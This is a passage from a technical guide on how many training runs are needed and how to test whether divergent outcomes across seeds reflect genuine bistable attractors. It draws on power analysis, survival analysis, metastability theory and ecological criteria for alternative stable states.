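Most advice about numbers of seeds concerns the average score. The usual calculation gives the number of runs per condition as

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation across runs and Δ is the difference in means we want to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, applies this kind of calculation to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per condition, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

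Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, work through this kind of power analysis for reinforcement learning. They begin by comparing five runs each of two supposedly different algorithms and get a significant difference (p = 0.031), then reveal that all ten runs used the same algorithm. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, had found something similar when they split ten runs that differed only by seed into two sets of five. Their test, averaged over the whole of training, gave p = 0.0016.

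For two variants that really did differ, Colas and colleagues calculated that five runs of each would miss a difference of the observed size 51% of the time, and ten runs of each would miss it 19% of the time. These figures depend on a standard deviation estimated from a pilot experiment, and that estimate is unreliable if the pilot is small. In one of their examples, a pilot of five runs happens to underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, so the researcher plans 7 runs per condition when 17 are needed. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula suggests.

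Comparing means can work even when outcomes split into two groups. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated scores with two equal peaks. With 20 runs per condition, Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances, detected a difference of one standard deviation in 87% of experiments, about as often as for normally distributed scores. But the simulation shifted both peaks together. When training sometimes collapses, a change may alter the share of runs that collapse without changing the scores within either group, and comparing means can't distinguish this from a shift in the scores of the working runs.

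The three agents in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* scored 0%, 0% and 85%. Their mean is 28% and their standard deviation is 49 points, so the common format "mean ± standard deviation" would give a range from −21% to 77%. A score of −21% is impossible, the working agent's 85% lies outside the range, and no agent scored near the mean.

Averages can also hide a real improvement. Suppose half the runs collapse to 0% and the others reach 85%, and a change to the method raises the working runs to 95% without affecting the collapse rate. The mean rises by only 5 points, while the standard deviation is about 45, so by the formula above, detecting the improvement would take about 1,300 runs per condition. If the working runs vary by only 3 points, a handful of them would be enough to show the 10-point gain.

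It is therefore better to report the collapse rate and the scores of the working runs separately. Comparing the scores still needs some care, because a change to the method may affect which runs collapse. If it prevents some runs from collapsing but leaves them with mediocre scores, the average among working runs falls even though no run has got worse.

Colas and colleagues note that a standard deviation represents the spread well only when scores are roughly normal, and they suggest percentile ranges for other cases. But if the runs form two tight groups, a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile would still hide the gap between them. For experiments with fewer than about ten runs, they advise plotting the learning curve of every run, which is more useful here.

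### What counts as an independent run

All these calculations assume independent runs. A run is independent if researchers draw all its random choices afresh and carry nothing over from another run except what the stated configuration includes. A run continued from another run's saved weights is a fork, so researchers can't count it as a new run when they estimate an overall rate.

Fixing one random choice for all the runs makes their results correlated. If V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the average of k runs has the variance

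V/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρV.

The first term shrinks as we add runs, but the second approaches ρV, so no number of correlated runs can give a more precise average than 1/ρ independent ones. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) use this formula to explain the counterintuitive result that varying more sources of randomness can make an average more precise, because the runs become less correlated.

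The size of the effect depends on the length of training. After a single epoch, Jordan found 25 to 40% less variance when only one source varied. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.25 to 0.40, so any number of such runs would be worth at most 2.5 to 4 independent ones. After 64 epochs, the effect had almost disappeared.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured each source of variation separately on five tasks, with 200 runs per source. Resampling the training data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. Even in the task where varying only the initial weights worked best, the average of 100 runs was about as precise as the average of two fully independent runs. However, they count runs as fully independent only if each one includes a new search for good hyperparameters (settings such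 as the learning rate). Testing whether one configuration has two outcomes requires keeping those settings fixed.

Using the same data order in every run can also distort the estimated collapse rate. Suppose half of all possible data orders lead to collapse, whatever the initial weights. If twenty runs used different initial weights but the same data order, either all of them would collapse or none would. If none did, the one-sided bound would put the collapse rate below 14%, although the true rate across data orders is 50%.

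| Source of difference | For estimating the overall rate |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Draw afresh for each run; in fine-tuning, keep the pretrained weights and draw only the new layers |
| Data order | Draw afresh for each run |
| Sampling of answers or actions | Draw afresh for each run, with separate random numbers for each request within a run |
| Hardware and software versions | Keep them the same, or assign runs to machines at random and record which run used which |
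| Learning rate and other settings | Keep them the same |

One option for finding out whether the initial weights or the data order matters is a separate experiment that combines four sets of initial weights with four data orders, giving 16 runs. If all the runs with the same initial weights end the same way regardless of data order, the weights probably decide the outcome. However, these 16 runs give a less precise estimate of the overall rate than 16 independent runs would, because each set of weights and each data order is used four times.

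### Differences between machines

Even when every seed is fixed, runs can differ much more in their accuracy on one kind of test item than in their overall score. In the 16 runs behind the 2.9% difference in accuracy mentioned earlier, Pham and colleagues found that accuracy on images of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%.

Besides rounding errors, they point to two other features of the software. Parallel processes may finish preparing the data in a different order, and libraries may time several versions of the same operation at the start of a run and use whichever is fastest that time. Researchers can control all of these, but running everything in a strict sequence may make training impractically slow.

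The collapses in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* show how hard it can be to attribute an outcome to hardware. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained world models, networks that predict how an environment responds to actions. A planner then tried out possible actions inside each model to land a simulated spacecraft. In the five collapsed runs, landing performance worsened even though the models' prediction error on recorded flights typically kept falling.

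None of the models trained with the same eight seeds on Reacher, a task with a simulated arm, collapsed. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.03 for five collapses in eight runs against none in eight, which is reasonable evidence that the task matters. The evidence about the hardware is much weaker. With seed 12345, the average return over the last ten saved models was −31.9 on an RTX 3080 graphics card and +157.6 on an RTX 5090. But each card had only one uninterrupted run, and one collapse in one run against none in one gives a one-sided p-value of 0.5.

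The card may have caused the difference, or two runs on the same card might have differed just as much. Smolyanskiy and Shock do not claim to have identified the cause. Repeating the seed four times on each card would be a fair test. Four collapses on one card and none on the other would give a two-sided p-value of 0.03. If one card always led to collapse, the two outcomes would come from different conditions, and this comparison would not be evidence of bistability.

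### A collapse caused by reusing a seed

A single run can also reuse the same random choices, which alone can cause a collapse. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied language models trained repeatedly on their own output. In each generation, a model wrote continuations of 4,200 prompts, a filter kept 2,100 of them, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on those texts. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences in the output that were unique. For one model, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when every generation used seed 42, but ended at 0.95 when each generation used a new seed.

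The cause was the way vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, handles seeds. To choose the next token, it draws a random number from an exponential distribution for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If every request in a batch has the same seed, they all get the same random numbers at each step. A token with probability p and random number x then wins with probability

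exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

For example, a token with a probability of 20% and a random number of 0.05 would be chosen in 82% of the requests where it has that probability. Each text is still a fair sample from the model, but many texts in the batch have the same favoured words at the same positions. Training on these texts makes those words more probable, and if the same random numbers are used in the next generation, the words are chosen even more often.

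Liu and Han separated the two parts of this explanation by testing four ways of assigning seeds. The table shows the share of unique four-word sequences after three generations.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all requests, the same in every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One seed for all requests, new in every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| A different seed for each request, the same in every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
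| A different seed for each request, new in every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The rapid loss of diversity occurred only when requests shared their random numbers and the same numbers were reused in every generation. Ordinary variation can't explain this, because repeating a run with the same seed changed the result by up to 0.017, and moving it to another computing cluster changed it by up to 0.07.

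Training the same models with other seeds would not have revealed that diversity collapsed because of how each run reused its seed. When Liu and Han used seed 43 instead of 42, diversity still collapsed in all three models they report for that comparison. Someone who saw every run collapse would probably have concluded that training on a model's own output has a single, degenerate attractor. But using independent seeds for the requests prevented the rapid loss of diversity in all seven models that had shown it.

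Checking how many texts begin with the same three words can reveal shared random numbers before training. In five untrained models, 6% to 9% of texts began with the same three words as another text when the requests shared a seed, compared with at most 0.3% when they did not. The same check makes sense for GRPO, because answers that share random numbers may be too similar to compare usefully.

### Confirming a split with new runs

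Researchers often notice a split first and then calculate how surprising it is. Suppose a method collapses in 5% of runs. At least two of three runs would collapse in only 0.7% of experiments. But if 100 research groups each trained such a method three times, there would be a 52% chance of at least one group seeing this result, and any group that did would be the most likely to write about it. The runs that suggested a split are therefore a good source for a hypothesis, but testing it requires fresh runs.

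In the first version of their paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock reported that a statistic calculated from the world model followed its rise and collapse, with a correlation of −0.71 in one run. When they trained more models, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79 across runs, and both the collapsed and the healthy runs included positive and negative correlations. They therefore withdrew the claim that the statistic could predict performance.

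Their search for a replacement was much more careful. They examined 108 summaries of other measurements in 17 runs. To allow for the number of candidates, they compared the strongest correlations with the strongest found after shuffling the outcomes, and none passed this test. The best candidate had a correlation of 0.82 in the original runs, but in twelve new runs its correlations with their two measures of collapse were only −0.17 and −0.09. They also set an early-warning rule using 19 runs and applied it unchanged to 13 later ones. It caught two collapses, missed seven and gave one false alarm.

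Researchers who want to confirm a split should make their main decisions before the new runs begin. Preregistration means writing these decisions in a dated document, preferably a public one, so that others can compare the plan with the report. For comparing learning curves, Colas and colleagues similarly advise choosing the criterion for a conclusion before running any test.

The plan needs new seeds and an exact rule for classifying runs, including the outcome measure, the cut-offs, the training horizon and which saved model to evaluate. In one comparison, Smolyanskiy and Shock chose the best of 20 saved agents, which averaged a return of 217 on the episodes used to choose it but 190 on new ones. Evaluating the final model, or choosing a model on one set of episodes and testing it on another, avoids this bias.

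The plan also needs a rule for the number of runs. If a researcher keeps starting new runs until one collapses, then reports the share that collapsed, a true rate of 10% will be reported as 26% on average, because the experiment always ends on a collapse. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this bias. If computing time is scarce, the plan can allow an early stop, but the analysis then has to account for it.

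The report has to include all runs, even failed ones. Henderson and colleagues criticised papers that selected only the best few of several runs. If half of all runs collapse, a researcher who trains six and reports the best three has a 66% chance of reporting no collapses, compared with 12.5% for three unselected runs. The plan should also include a rule for crashed runs. A power cut is a good reason to repeat a run, but a numerical overflow may be the collapse under study and should count as an outcome.

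Three new runs are too few to check the original result. Even if the true collapse rate is two thirds, three runs would give two collapses only 44% of the time, and all three would end the same way 33% of the time. A better plan is to train enough new runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer outcome at least twice. That takes 13 runs if its rate is one third, or 22 if it is 20%. If all 22 runs end in the same class, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the other outcome's rate is about 13%, which suggests that the original split was a rare event or came from some unrecorded difference.

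Once the split has reappeared under the original configuration, the next step is to repeat the experiment with another model family to test how general the finding is. If researchers change the model and the seeds together and the split disappears, they can't tell whether it was never real or was specific to the first model. The second family also needs enough runs, since three successful ones would still be consistent with a collapse rate of up to 63%.

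## Checking that the outcomes last

A split that reappears in fresh runs can still be temporary. Suppose every run of some method eventually collapses, so there is only one attractor, but the time of the collapse is random. If the chance of collapse is the same at every step, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and the probability that a run still works at step t is

S(t) = exp(−t/m),

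where m is the mean waiting time. If researchers stop all runs at step m, each has a 37% chance of not having collapsed yet. The probability that exactly two of three runs have collapsed is 3 × 0.632² × 0.368, or 44%, which makes this the most likely result.

Repeating the experiment with the same horizon would not reveal the mistake. Of 100 new runs, about 63 would collapse and 37 would not, and the scores could easily pass a test for two peaks. The experimenter has to change the horizon to see that these proportions are not fixed.

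| Training horizon | Runs that have collapsed | Chance that exactly two of three have collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the mean waiting time | 39% | 28% |
| Equal to the mean | 63% | 44% |
| Twice the mean | 86% | 30% |
| Four times the mean | 98% | 5% |

If training has two attractors and runs never escape from one to the other, the share of collapsed runs would eventually stop rising. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, one of the three agents collapsed late, so it is hard to rule out that every run would eventually collapse, each at a random time.

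### Runs that stop before anything happens

If a run still works when training stops, we know only that any collapse would come after the last step. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored and use survival analysis to handle it. *Too much information* (2022) applies survival analysis to programs that search for solutions to logic problems, where some searches hit a time limit before they finish.

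The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs that have not collapsed by time t:

S(t) = product over collapse times tᵢ ≤ t of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where dᵢ is the number of runs that collapse at tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before. Take six runs. Three collapse at steps 200, 400 and 700, one stops at step 500 because its computing time runs out, and two reach step 1,000 intact. The estimate falls to 5/6 at step 200 and to 5/6 × 4/5 = 67% at step 400. Only three runs remain under observation at step 700, so it then falls to 67% × 2/3 = 44%. Counting the interrupted run as a success would give 50%, and leaving it out would give 40%.

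This works only if the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to an approaching collapse. If researchers stop runs that start to look bad and record them as interrupted, the curve will be too high.

Leaving out slow runs can also hide variation between seeds. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) studies how long networks stay on a plateau before they make progress, and finds that the time varies substantially between seeds. But its comparison of three seeds includes only the conditions in which all three finished within 50,000 steps. This excludes any condition with a slower run, so the full variation could be larger.

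### How long a plateau has to be

If the Kaplan–Meier curve levels off well above zero, some runs may be in a state they do not leave. However, the curve is always flat after the last observed collapse. In the example above, it stays at 44% from step 700 to step 1,000, which is very weak evidence of such a state.

Extending the surviving runs provides a real test. Under a constant collapse rate, each collapse is equally likely to fall on any of the steps that working runs complete. If the original experiment contains A such steps and d collapses, and the extension adds B steps with no collapse, the probability that all d collapses fall in the original part is roughly

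(A/(A + B))ᵈ.

Three of the six runs collapsed, and together the six completed 3,800 steps before collapsing or stopping. For the probability to drop to 5%, the survivors need about 6,500 more combined steps without a collapse. That is 3,250 steps for each of the two runs that reached step 1,000, or more than three times the original horizon. With more runs, each survivor needs much less extra training. If eight of twelve runs collapse by a horizon equal to the mean waiting time, the four survivors typically need just under one more horizon each.

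The calculation assumes a constant collapse rate. A common model that lets the rate change is the Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The rate is constant if k is 1, rises over time if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Suppose 37% of runs survive the first horizon. If all of these survivors eventually collapse, the share that gets through a second horizon of the same length is 37% for k = 1, 19% for k = 1.4 and 54% for k = 0.7. Running the survivors longer without seeing a collapse is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting state when the rate falls over time, as it does if some runs are more fragile than others and collapse first.

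Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a Weibull model to the time networks took to grok. Grokking is when a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Kataria trained small networks on modular arithmetic under 384 configurations, almost all with a single seed. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps and 59 did not. The fitted shape was 1.4, so a network that had not yet grokked became moderately more likely to do so over time.

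Kataria also conjectures that memorisation is a stable state when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is below about 1.0, so that longer training would not help. The evidence for this is weak. Only 192 configurations had a weight decay of 1.0 or more, so at least 105 of the 297 successes must have had a lower weight decay. Under the paper's scaling law, cutting weight decay to a tenth would make grokking take about 4.4 times as long. Slower grokking alone would leave more runs unfinished at step 150,000, even if none were permanently stuck. When Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each, grokking times varied most in a configuration near the boundary, where chance could decide whether a network grokked before training ended.

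### When the learning rate freezes a run

Extending a run is not informative if its learning rate has already decayed to zero, because the run then stays wherever it is. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) models training near a minimum as

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜd)xₜ − ηₜξₜ,

where x is the distance from the minimum, ηₜ the learning rate at step t, d the curvature of the loss and ξₜ the random error in the gradient. As ηₜ shrinks, so do both the movement towards the minimum and the random kicks.

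Suppose the learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 1% per step, and the curvature is 0.02. The learning rates over the whole run add up to 10. Without noise, the run ends at about e^(−0.02 × 10), or 82%, of its original distance from the minimum. Its loss curve flattens even though the run has covered less than a fifth of that distance. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, it would halve the remaining distance about every 350 steps.

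The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that exponential decay often stops training before it has converged. Azizian and colleagues explain that classical convergence proofs avoid this problem by requiring the learning rates to have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one. A schedule that reaches zero at a fixed step cannot meet the first condition.

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) explains that the learning rate controls both the noise and the time scale, so lowering it also makes escape from a metastable state less likely. The loss of noise can matter more than the shorter steps. *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020) compares learning rates of 0.1 and 0.05 on a loss with several minima, with twice as many steps at the lower rate to make up for their smaller size. Training at the higher rate still reached the global minimum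 much faster.

A Kaplan–Meier curve that levels off just as the learning rate decays is poor evidence of two attractors, because the low learning rate may be all that keeps runs from switching groups. A better test continues each run from a checkpoint saved before the decay, with the learning rate held constant. Raising the learning rate again after the decay gives results that are harder to interpret, because the sudden change may itself cause a collapse. If the groups last only because of the decay, we can still say that this schedule produces two outcomes, but not that training has two attractors.

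### Escape from a metastable state

The exponential law for escape times takes a simple form in the two-dimensional example of Azizian and colleagues. The mean number of steps to reach the lowest minimum is roughly

exp(2ΔL/(ησ²)),

where ΔL is the height that the run may have to climb, η the learning rate and σ² the variance of the gradient noise. Constant factors aside, if the exponent is 5, halving the learning rate raises the mean from about 150 steps to 22,000.

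Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately trapped a small network in a metastable state. The network had 170 weights, no nonlinear units and two features to learn. They used a strong penalty on large weights to make it keep only one feature or neither, then lowered the penalty to a level at which the best solution used both. The network found this solution in about 10 epochs when it started from random weights. When it started with one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs, then suddenly learned the other. When it started with neither, it took more than 10,000 epochs, including a long stop at one feature. If the experiment had ended after 5,000 epochs, the differences between these networks would have looked permanent.

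Ersoy and Wiesner then varied the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.005. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate (R² = 0.991), as the exponential law predicts. But the batch size was 64 throughout, so the experiment tested only the dependence on the learning rate. The effective barrier inferred from the escape times was 0.15, about 50 times the barrier of 0.003 along the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in weight space. Since the barrier appears in the exponent, an escape time calculated from the height of the loss barrier alone could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

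The exponential law may not hold for larger networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that the law assumes noise of the same strength everywhere and in every direction. The noise of stochastic gradient descent depends on the current weights, and the review concludes that the analogy breaks down. It is therefore risky to raise the learning rate to provoke escapes and then extrapolate back to the original rate. The risk is greater because changing the learning rate can also create or remove attractors.

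The order of the training data matters too. In *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD*, Li (2026) continued training four kinds of image network from saved states and recorded when their weights first moved a set distance away. Using each batch four times in a row on average, instead of drawing a new one each step, shortened the mean exit time by 9% to 59%, depending on the network. Using each batch 20 times on average shortened it for two networks and lengthened it for the other two. The noise in a single step was equally strong in every case. With four seeds per network, Li treats the uncertainty ranges as descriptive only, and moving a set distance doesn't show that the weights left a basin. Still, a researcher who extends a run should keep the original method of drawing batches.

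Li stopped all runs after 1,000 updates and so reports the restricted mean, which is the average time to exit or to the cut-off, whichever comes first. This is useful when some runs have not exited by the cut-off. It equals the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to the cut-off, which is 700 steps for the six runs in the earlier example.

### Does a run return after a small push?

A short experiment can distinguish some slow transients from stable states. Researchers make two copies of a saved training state, add a small random change to the weights of one, and continue training both with the same randomness. If the state is stable, the difference between the copies should shrink. In the double well, a displacement from +1 shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t), so less than 2% of it remains after two time units.

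With the ghost at h = 0.39, by contrast, pushing a run near −0.58 to the right makes it leave faster, while pushing it to the left makes it drift back at first. The test therefore needs pushes of several sizes in several directions. It should also compare the models' outputs rather than their weights.

A state can be temporary even if a run consistently returns to it after small pushes. In the noisy double well at D = 0.06, a run returns from small pushes but eventually crosses to the other side. A run can also fail to return without being about to leave. In GRPO, if every sampled answer gets the same reward, all the relative scores are zero, so the reward does not move the model in any direction. A collapsed model may then stay wherever the push leaves it.

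### Abilities that appear at random times

Language models give a clear example of outcomes that differ because of timing. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and had 154 checkpoints.

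In one task, the model is given a sequence, followed by the same sequence without its last item, and has to supply that item. Baherwani and colleagues counted a model as successful if it gave the right token the highest probability at the final checkpoint. They used binary search to find the first checkpoint where it did. This takes only about eight evaluations per model, but it assumes that a model never loses the ability once it has it. They report that this assumption holds in practice. Evaluating every checkpoint would still be safer in a study of whether outcomes last.

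At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned the task, but at different steps. A snapshot taken after the first model learned it but before the last one did would have shown both successes and failures, even though every run eventually succeeded. Pass/fail scoring would not have created this split, because the probability of the right token jumped between neighboring checkpoints.

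Among the smaller models, some seeds had still not learned the task at step 143,000. These runs are censored, so they could be permanent failures or just slow. Pythia's learning rate also falls during training, so some runs may have stopped changing before they could learn the task. Larger models learned earlier on average, and Baherwani and colleagues argue that this explains why Zhao and colleagues found higher success rates in larger models. If so, some of Zhao's clusters may reflect differences in when runs learn the task. Testing this would require training the unsuccessful runs for longer.

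Success also depended on the exact prompt, since models began solving different examples of the same task at different training steps. A later comparison of the 410-million-parameter models included only those that could solve every copying example, and seven of the ten seeds appear in it.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested what delayed learning. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it uses. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the performance. In a separate experiment, small models trained on sequences from a simple grid simulation made no progress in 10,000 steps when each state had 512 cells. With a bias towards the correct attention pattern, they began to learn within about 100 steps. The paper describes some of its hardest tasks as unlearnable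 after 10,000 steps, but the unaided models might have learned the pattern with more training.

### Runs that move apart and then closer together

Differences between runs can also shrink again during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of the same five Pythia sizes. They measured how much the models' predictions differed on 4,662 tokens of text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

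KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens s of p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

where p and q are the probabilities that two models give to the next token. It is zero if the predictions are identical. The average divergence between seeds went through four phases.

| Approximate steps | What the models predict | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Almost constant |
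| 16 to 256 | Overall word frequencies, with little use of context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Words that increasingly depend on context | Rises sharply |
| 2,000 to the end | Words in context, with better use of long passages | Falls slowly in larger models |

Comparing the runs at step 256 would suggest that the seed hardly matters, but by step 2,000 they would seem to be heading for different solutions. Larger models then became more alike again. The smallest mostly did not, and ended about as far apart as they had started. Prediction error fell throughout, so the loss curves did not show these changes.

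The final comparison also depends on the words tested. Predictions of common words became similar across seeds, while those of rare words ended further apart than at the start of training. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the learning rate was still increasing during the early phases, which may have affected the pattern. Their measure averages over pairs of models, so it shows how far apart the runs are but not whether they form groups. The main lesson for claims about attractors is to compare runs at several checkpoints, because a gap that is still shrinking at the last checkpoint is not a lasting difference.

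### Two lasting peaks with only one stable state

A system with only one stable state can still show two groups of outcomes after a longer wait. In 2010, To and Maheshri studied a synthetic gene circuit in yeast, in which a protein increases the activity of its own gene. Biologists often explain two levels of gene activity in such circuits by bistability, which normally requires several copies of the protein to reinforce each other's binding. This circuit had no such reinforcement, and its equations without noise had only one stable state, but the cells still formed two groups, one with low activity and one with high. Production of the short-lived protein fluctuated randomly, and the fluctuations were large enough to cause the split because the gene had several binding sites.

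To's doctoral thesis, *Transcriptional bursting in eukaryotic gene regulation* (2010), reports that the activity switches spontaneously between the two levels. An earlier conference abstract on the work, *Multiple Transcription Factor Binding Sites Can Lead to Noise-Induced Bistability* (2008), used a different term for the same behaviour, calling it bistable.

A simple equation shows how slow noise can have this effect. Let x change at the rate

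x′ = s(t) − x,

where s switches randomly between 0 and 1, at rate k in each direction. If we replace s by its average, ½, the only stable point is x = ½. With the random switching, the long-run distribution of x is proportional to (x(1 − x))^(k−1). This has a single peak at ½ if k is above 1, but two peaks, at 0 and 1, if k is below 1. When s switches slowly, x has time to get close to one end before s changes again.

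In *Nonlatching positive feedback enables robust bimodality*, Razooky, Cao and colleagues (2017) found a similar mechanism in HIV. The virus's genes switch on and off at random, and a viral protein slowed the switching enough to produce two groups of cells, even when the researchers removed the feedback loop. Their cut-off for the dip test was p < 0.3, much looser than the usual 0.05, so some of the individual distributions they counted as two-peaked may have had only one peak. They report that a second method agreed.

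Something similar could happen in training if the data alternated between long blocks of two kinds of material, each pulling the model towards a different behaviour. If the runs were at different points in this cycle, a histogram of their outcomes would keep its two peaks however long training continued, because as many runs would move one way as the other. Researchers therefore have to follow individual runs and record recoveries as well as collapses. A Kaplan–Meier curve of first collapses would not show the recoveries.

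## Testing whether the starting state decides the outcome

A difference between two groups of runs can last for as long as anyone trains them and still be caused by an unrecorded condition, such as the type of graphics card. The direct test of bistability is to continue training from one saved training state from each group, under the same conditions. If training has two attractors under those conditions, the working model keeps working and the collapsed model stays collapsed. If it has only one, both models eventually behave the same way.

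In the double well with a hidden tilt, the two groups of runs ended at 1.19 and −1.19. If we take one run from each group and set the tilt h to +0.5 for both, the run at 1.19 stays there, and the run at −1.19 crosses over and reaches 1.19 by about time 10. With no tilt, each run would stay on its own side.

Continuations from the two states need identical conditions, including the reward and a constant learning rate, but each should keep its own optimizer averages. Four continuations from each state are enough for a significant difference if none switches to the other state's behavior. Taking the states from several runs is better, because four continuations of one collapsed model only show what happens to that model.

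A collapsed model can also stay collapsed because identical answers give GRPO no reward signal, even if slightly more varied models would recover. The test should therefore include some collapsed starting models whose answers still vary a little.

### Raising and lowering a setting

The second test changes one setting slowly in both directions. In the double well, we start at h = −0.6, where only the left well exists, and raise h. The run stays on the left until that well disappears at h = 0.385, then jumps to the right. If we then lower h, the run stays on the right until h = −0.385. Between these two values, the state depends on whether h is rising or falling, so the plot shows a hysteresis loop 0.77 wide.

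Ramping too fast produces a similar loop even in a system with only one stable state. Suppose x moves 1% of the remaining distance to h at every step, so it always settles at h if h is held fixed. If h rises from 0 to 1 over 500 steps, x trails by nearly 0.2 and passes 0.5 only when h is about 0.7. As h falls back at the same rate, x passes 0.5 when h is about 0.3. The loop is almost 0.4 wide, entirely because x lags behind h.

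Repeating the ramp more slowly usually separates the two cases. With 5,000 steps instead of 500, the false loop shrinks to 0.04. The loop in the double well also shrinks at first, because a run needs time to leave a well that has just vanished, but then it levels off. Its width is about 0.95 when h changes by 0.01 per time unit, 0.81 at 0.001 and 0.78 at 0.0001.

Noise complicates this because it can push a run out of a well before the well disappears. A slower ramp gives the noise more time to do so, so even a genuine loop keeps narrowing as the ramp slows. It is therefore wise to combine ramps with runs started from both sides at a few fixed values inside the loop, where ramp speed doesn't matter.

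### What ecologists accept as evidence

Ecologists have faced the same problem since the 1960s, when they proposed that a community of species could settle into one of several stable states. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) explain that the diagnosis matters because, if a lake or grassland has alternative stable states, a gradual change may have little effect until it reaches a threshold, and the large shift that follows may be hard to reverse. They treat field observations as hints and look to experiments and models for stronger evidence. According to Beisner (2003), ecologists disagree about what counts as evidence partly because they use the term "alternative stable states" in two different contexts.

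Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) set the strictest criteria in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*. They accept four kinds of experiment, each of which has a counterpart in training.

| Test in ecology | Evidence for alternative states | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Shifts occur at different values when a condition rises and when it falls | Ramp one setting up and down |
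| Non-recovery | The system does not return after a disturbance | Change the weights or data briefly, then restore the original conditions |
| Divergence | Different initial states lead to different final states | Start from working and collapsed models |
| Random divergence | Identically treated replicates end in different states | Train runs that differ only by seed |

Each state also has to last for at least one complete turnover, the time it takes for every individual present at the start to die and be replaced. For a forest, this could be centuries. Training has no individuals to replace, but a reasonable equivalent would be several times as long as runs took to reach the state.

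Schröder and colleagues do not accept sudden shifts over time or two-peaked distributions as proof of multiple stable states. Such patterns can also come from a steep but continuous response to a changing condition, or from a slow cycle. For example, researchers often cited abrupt changes in the northern Pacific as shifts between stable states, but longer records suggest they were part of a regular long-term cycle. Demonstrating positive feedback is not enough either, because other feedbacks may outweigh it. The same objection applies to the argument that training must be bistable because collapse reinforces itself.

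When Schröder and colleagues checked 35 experiments against these criteria, they rejected 14 as tests, mostly because the experiments were too short. Of the other 21, 13 found alternative stable states and eight found none. Only seven of the 13 positive results were unambiguous. Ten of the 12 valid laboratory experiments found alternative states, but only three of the nine valid field experiments did. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.03 for this difference, so results from small, tightly controlled systems may not carry over to larger ones. Ten years later, Capon (2015) assessed studies of freshwater ecosystems and found that most that used such terms lacked convincing evidence or appropriate data.

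Most claims that neural network training has multiple attractors rest on random divergence, since the runs differ only by seed. Schröder and colleagues count this as strong evidence only if the experimenter controls the conditions and each state lasts. They treat a factor as an external condition only if the system does not affect it in turn. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so those data are part of the system. Training runs continued from different models will therefore use different data even in a fair test. The conditions to hold fixed are the prompts, the reward rule and the way the model samples its answers.

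### A model of collapse with three regimes

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) uses both two-sided starts and ramps. It studies test-time reinforcement learning, in which a language model samples several answers to a problem and gets a reward for those that agree with the majority. The method works without known correct answers, but it strengthens whichever answer is already the most common, so the model tends to collapse onto it. Adding an exploration term can prevent this by pulling the probabilities of the answers closer together.

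Their simplest model has one problem with n possible answers. If answer i has probability pᵢ, its logit zᵢ (the score from which the model computes the probability) changes at the rate

zᵢ′ = pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ),

where S is the sum of all the squared probabilities, or the chance that two samples agree, and c is the strength of exploration. The first term raises the answers that are more common than S and lowers the rest. The second pulls every probability towards 1/n.

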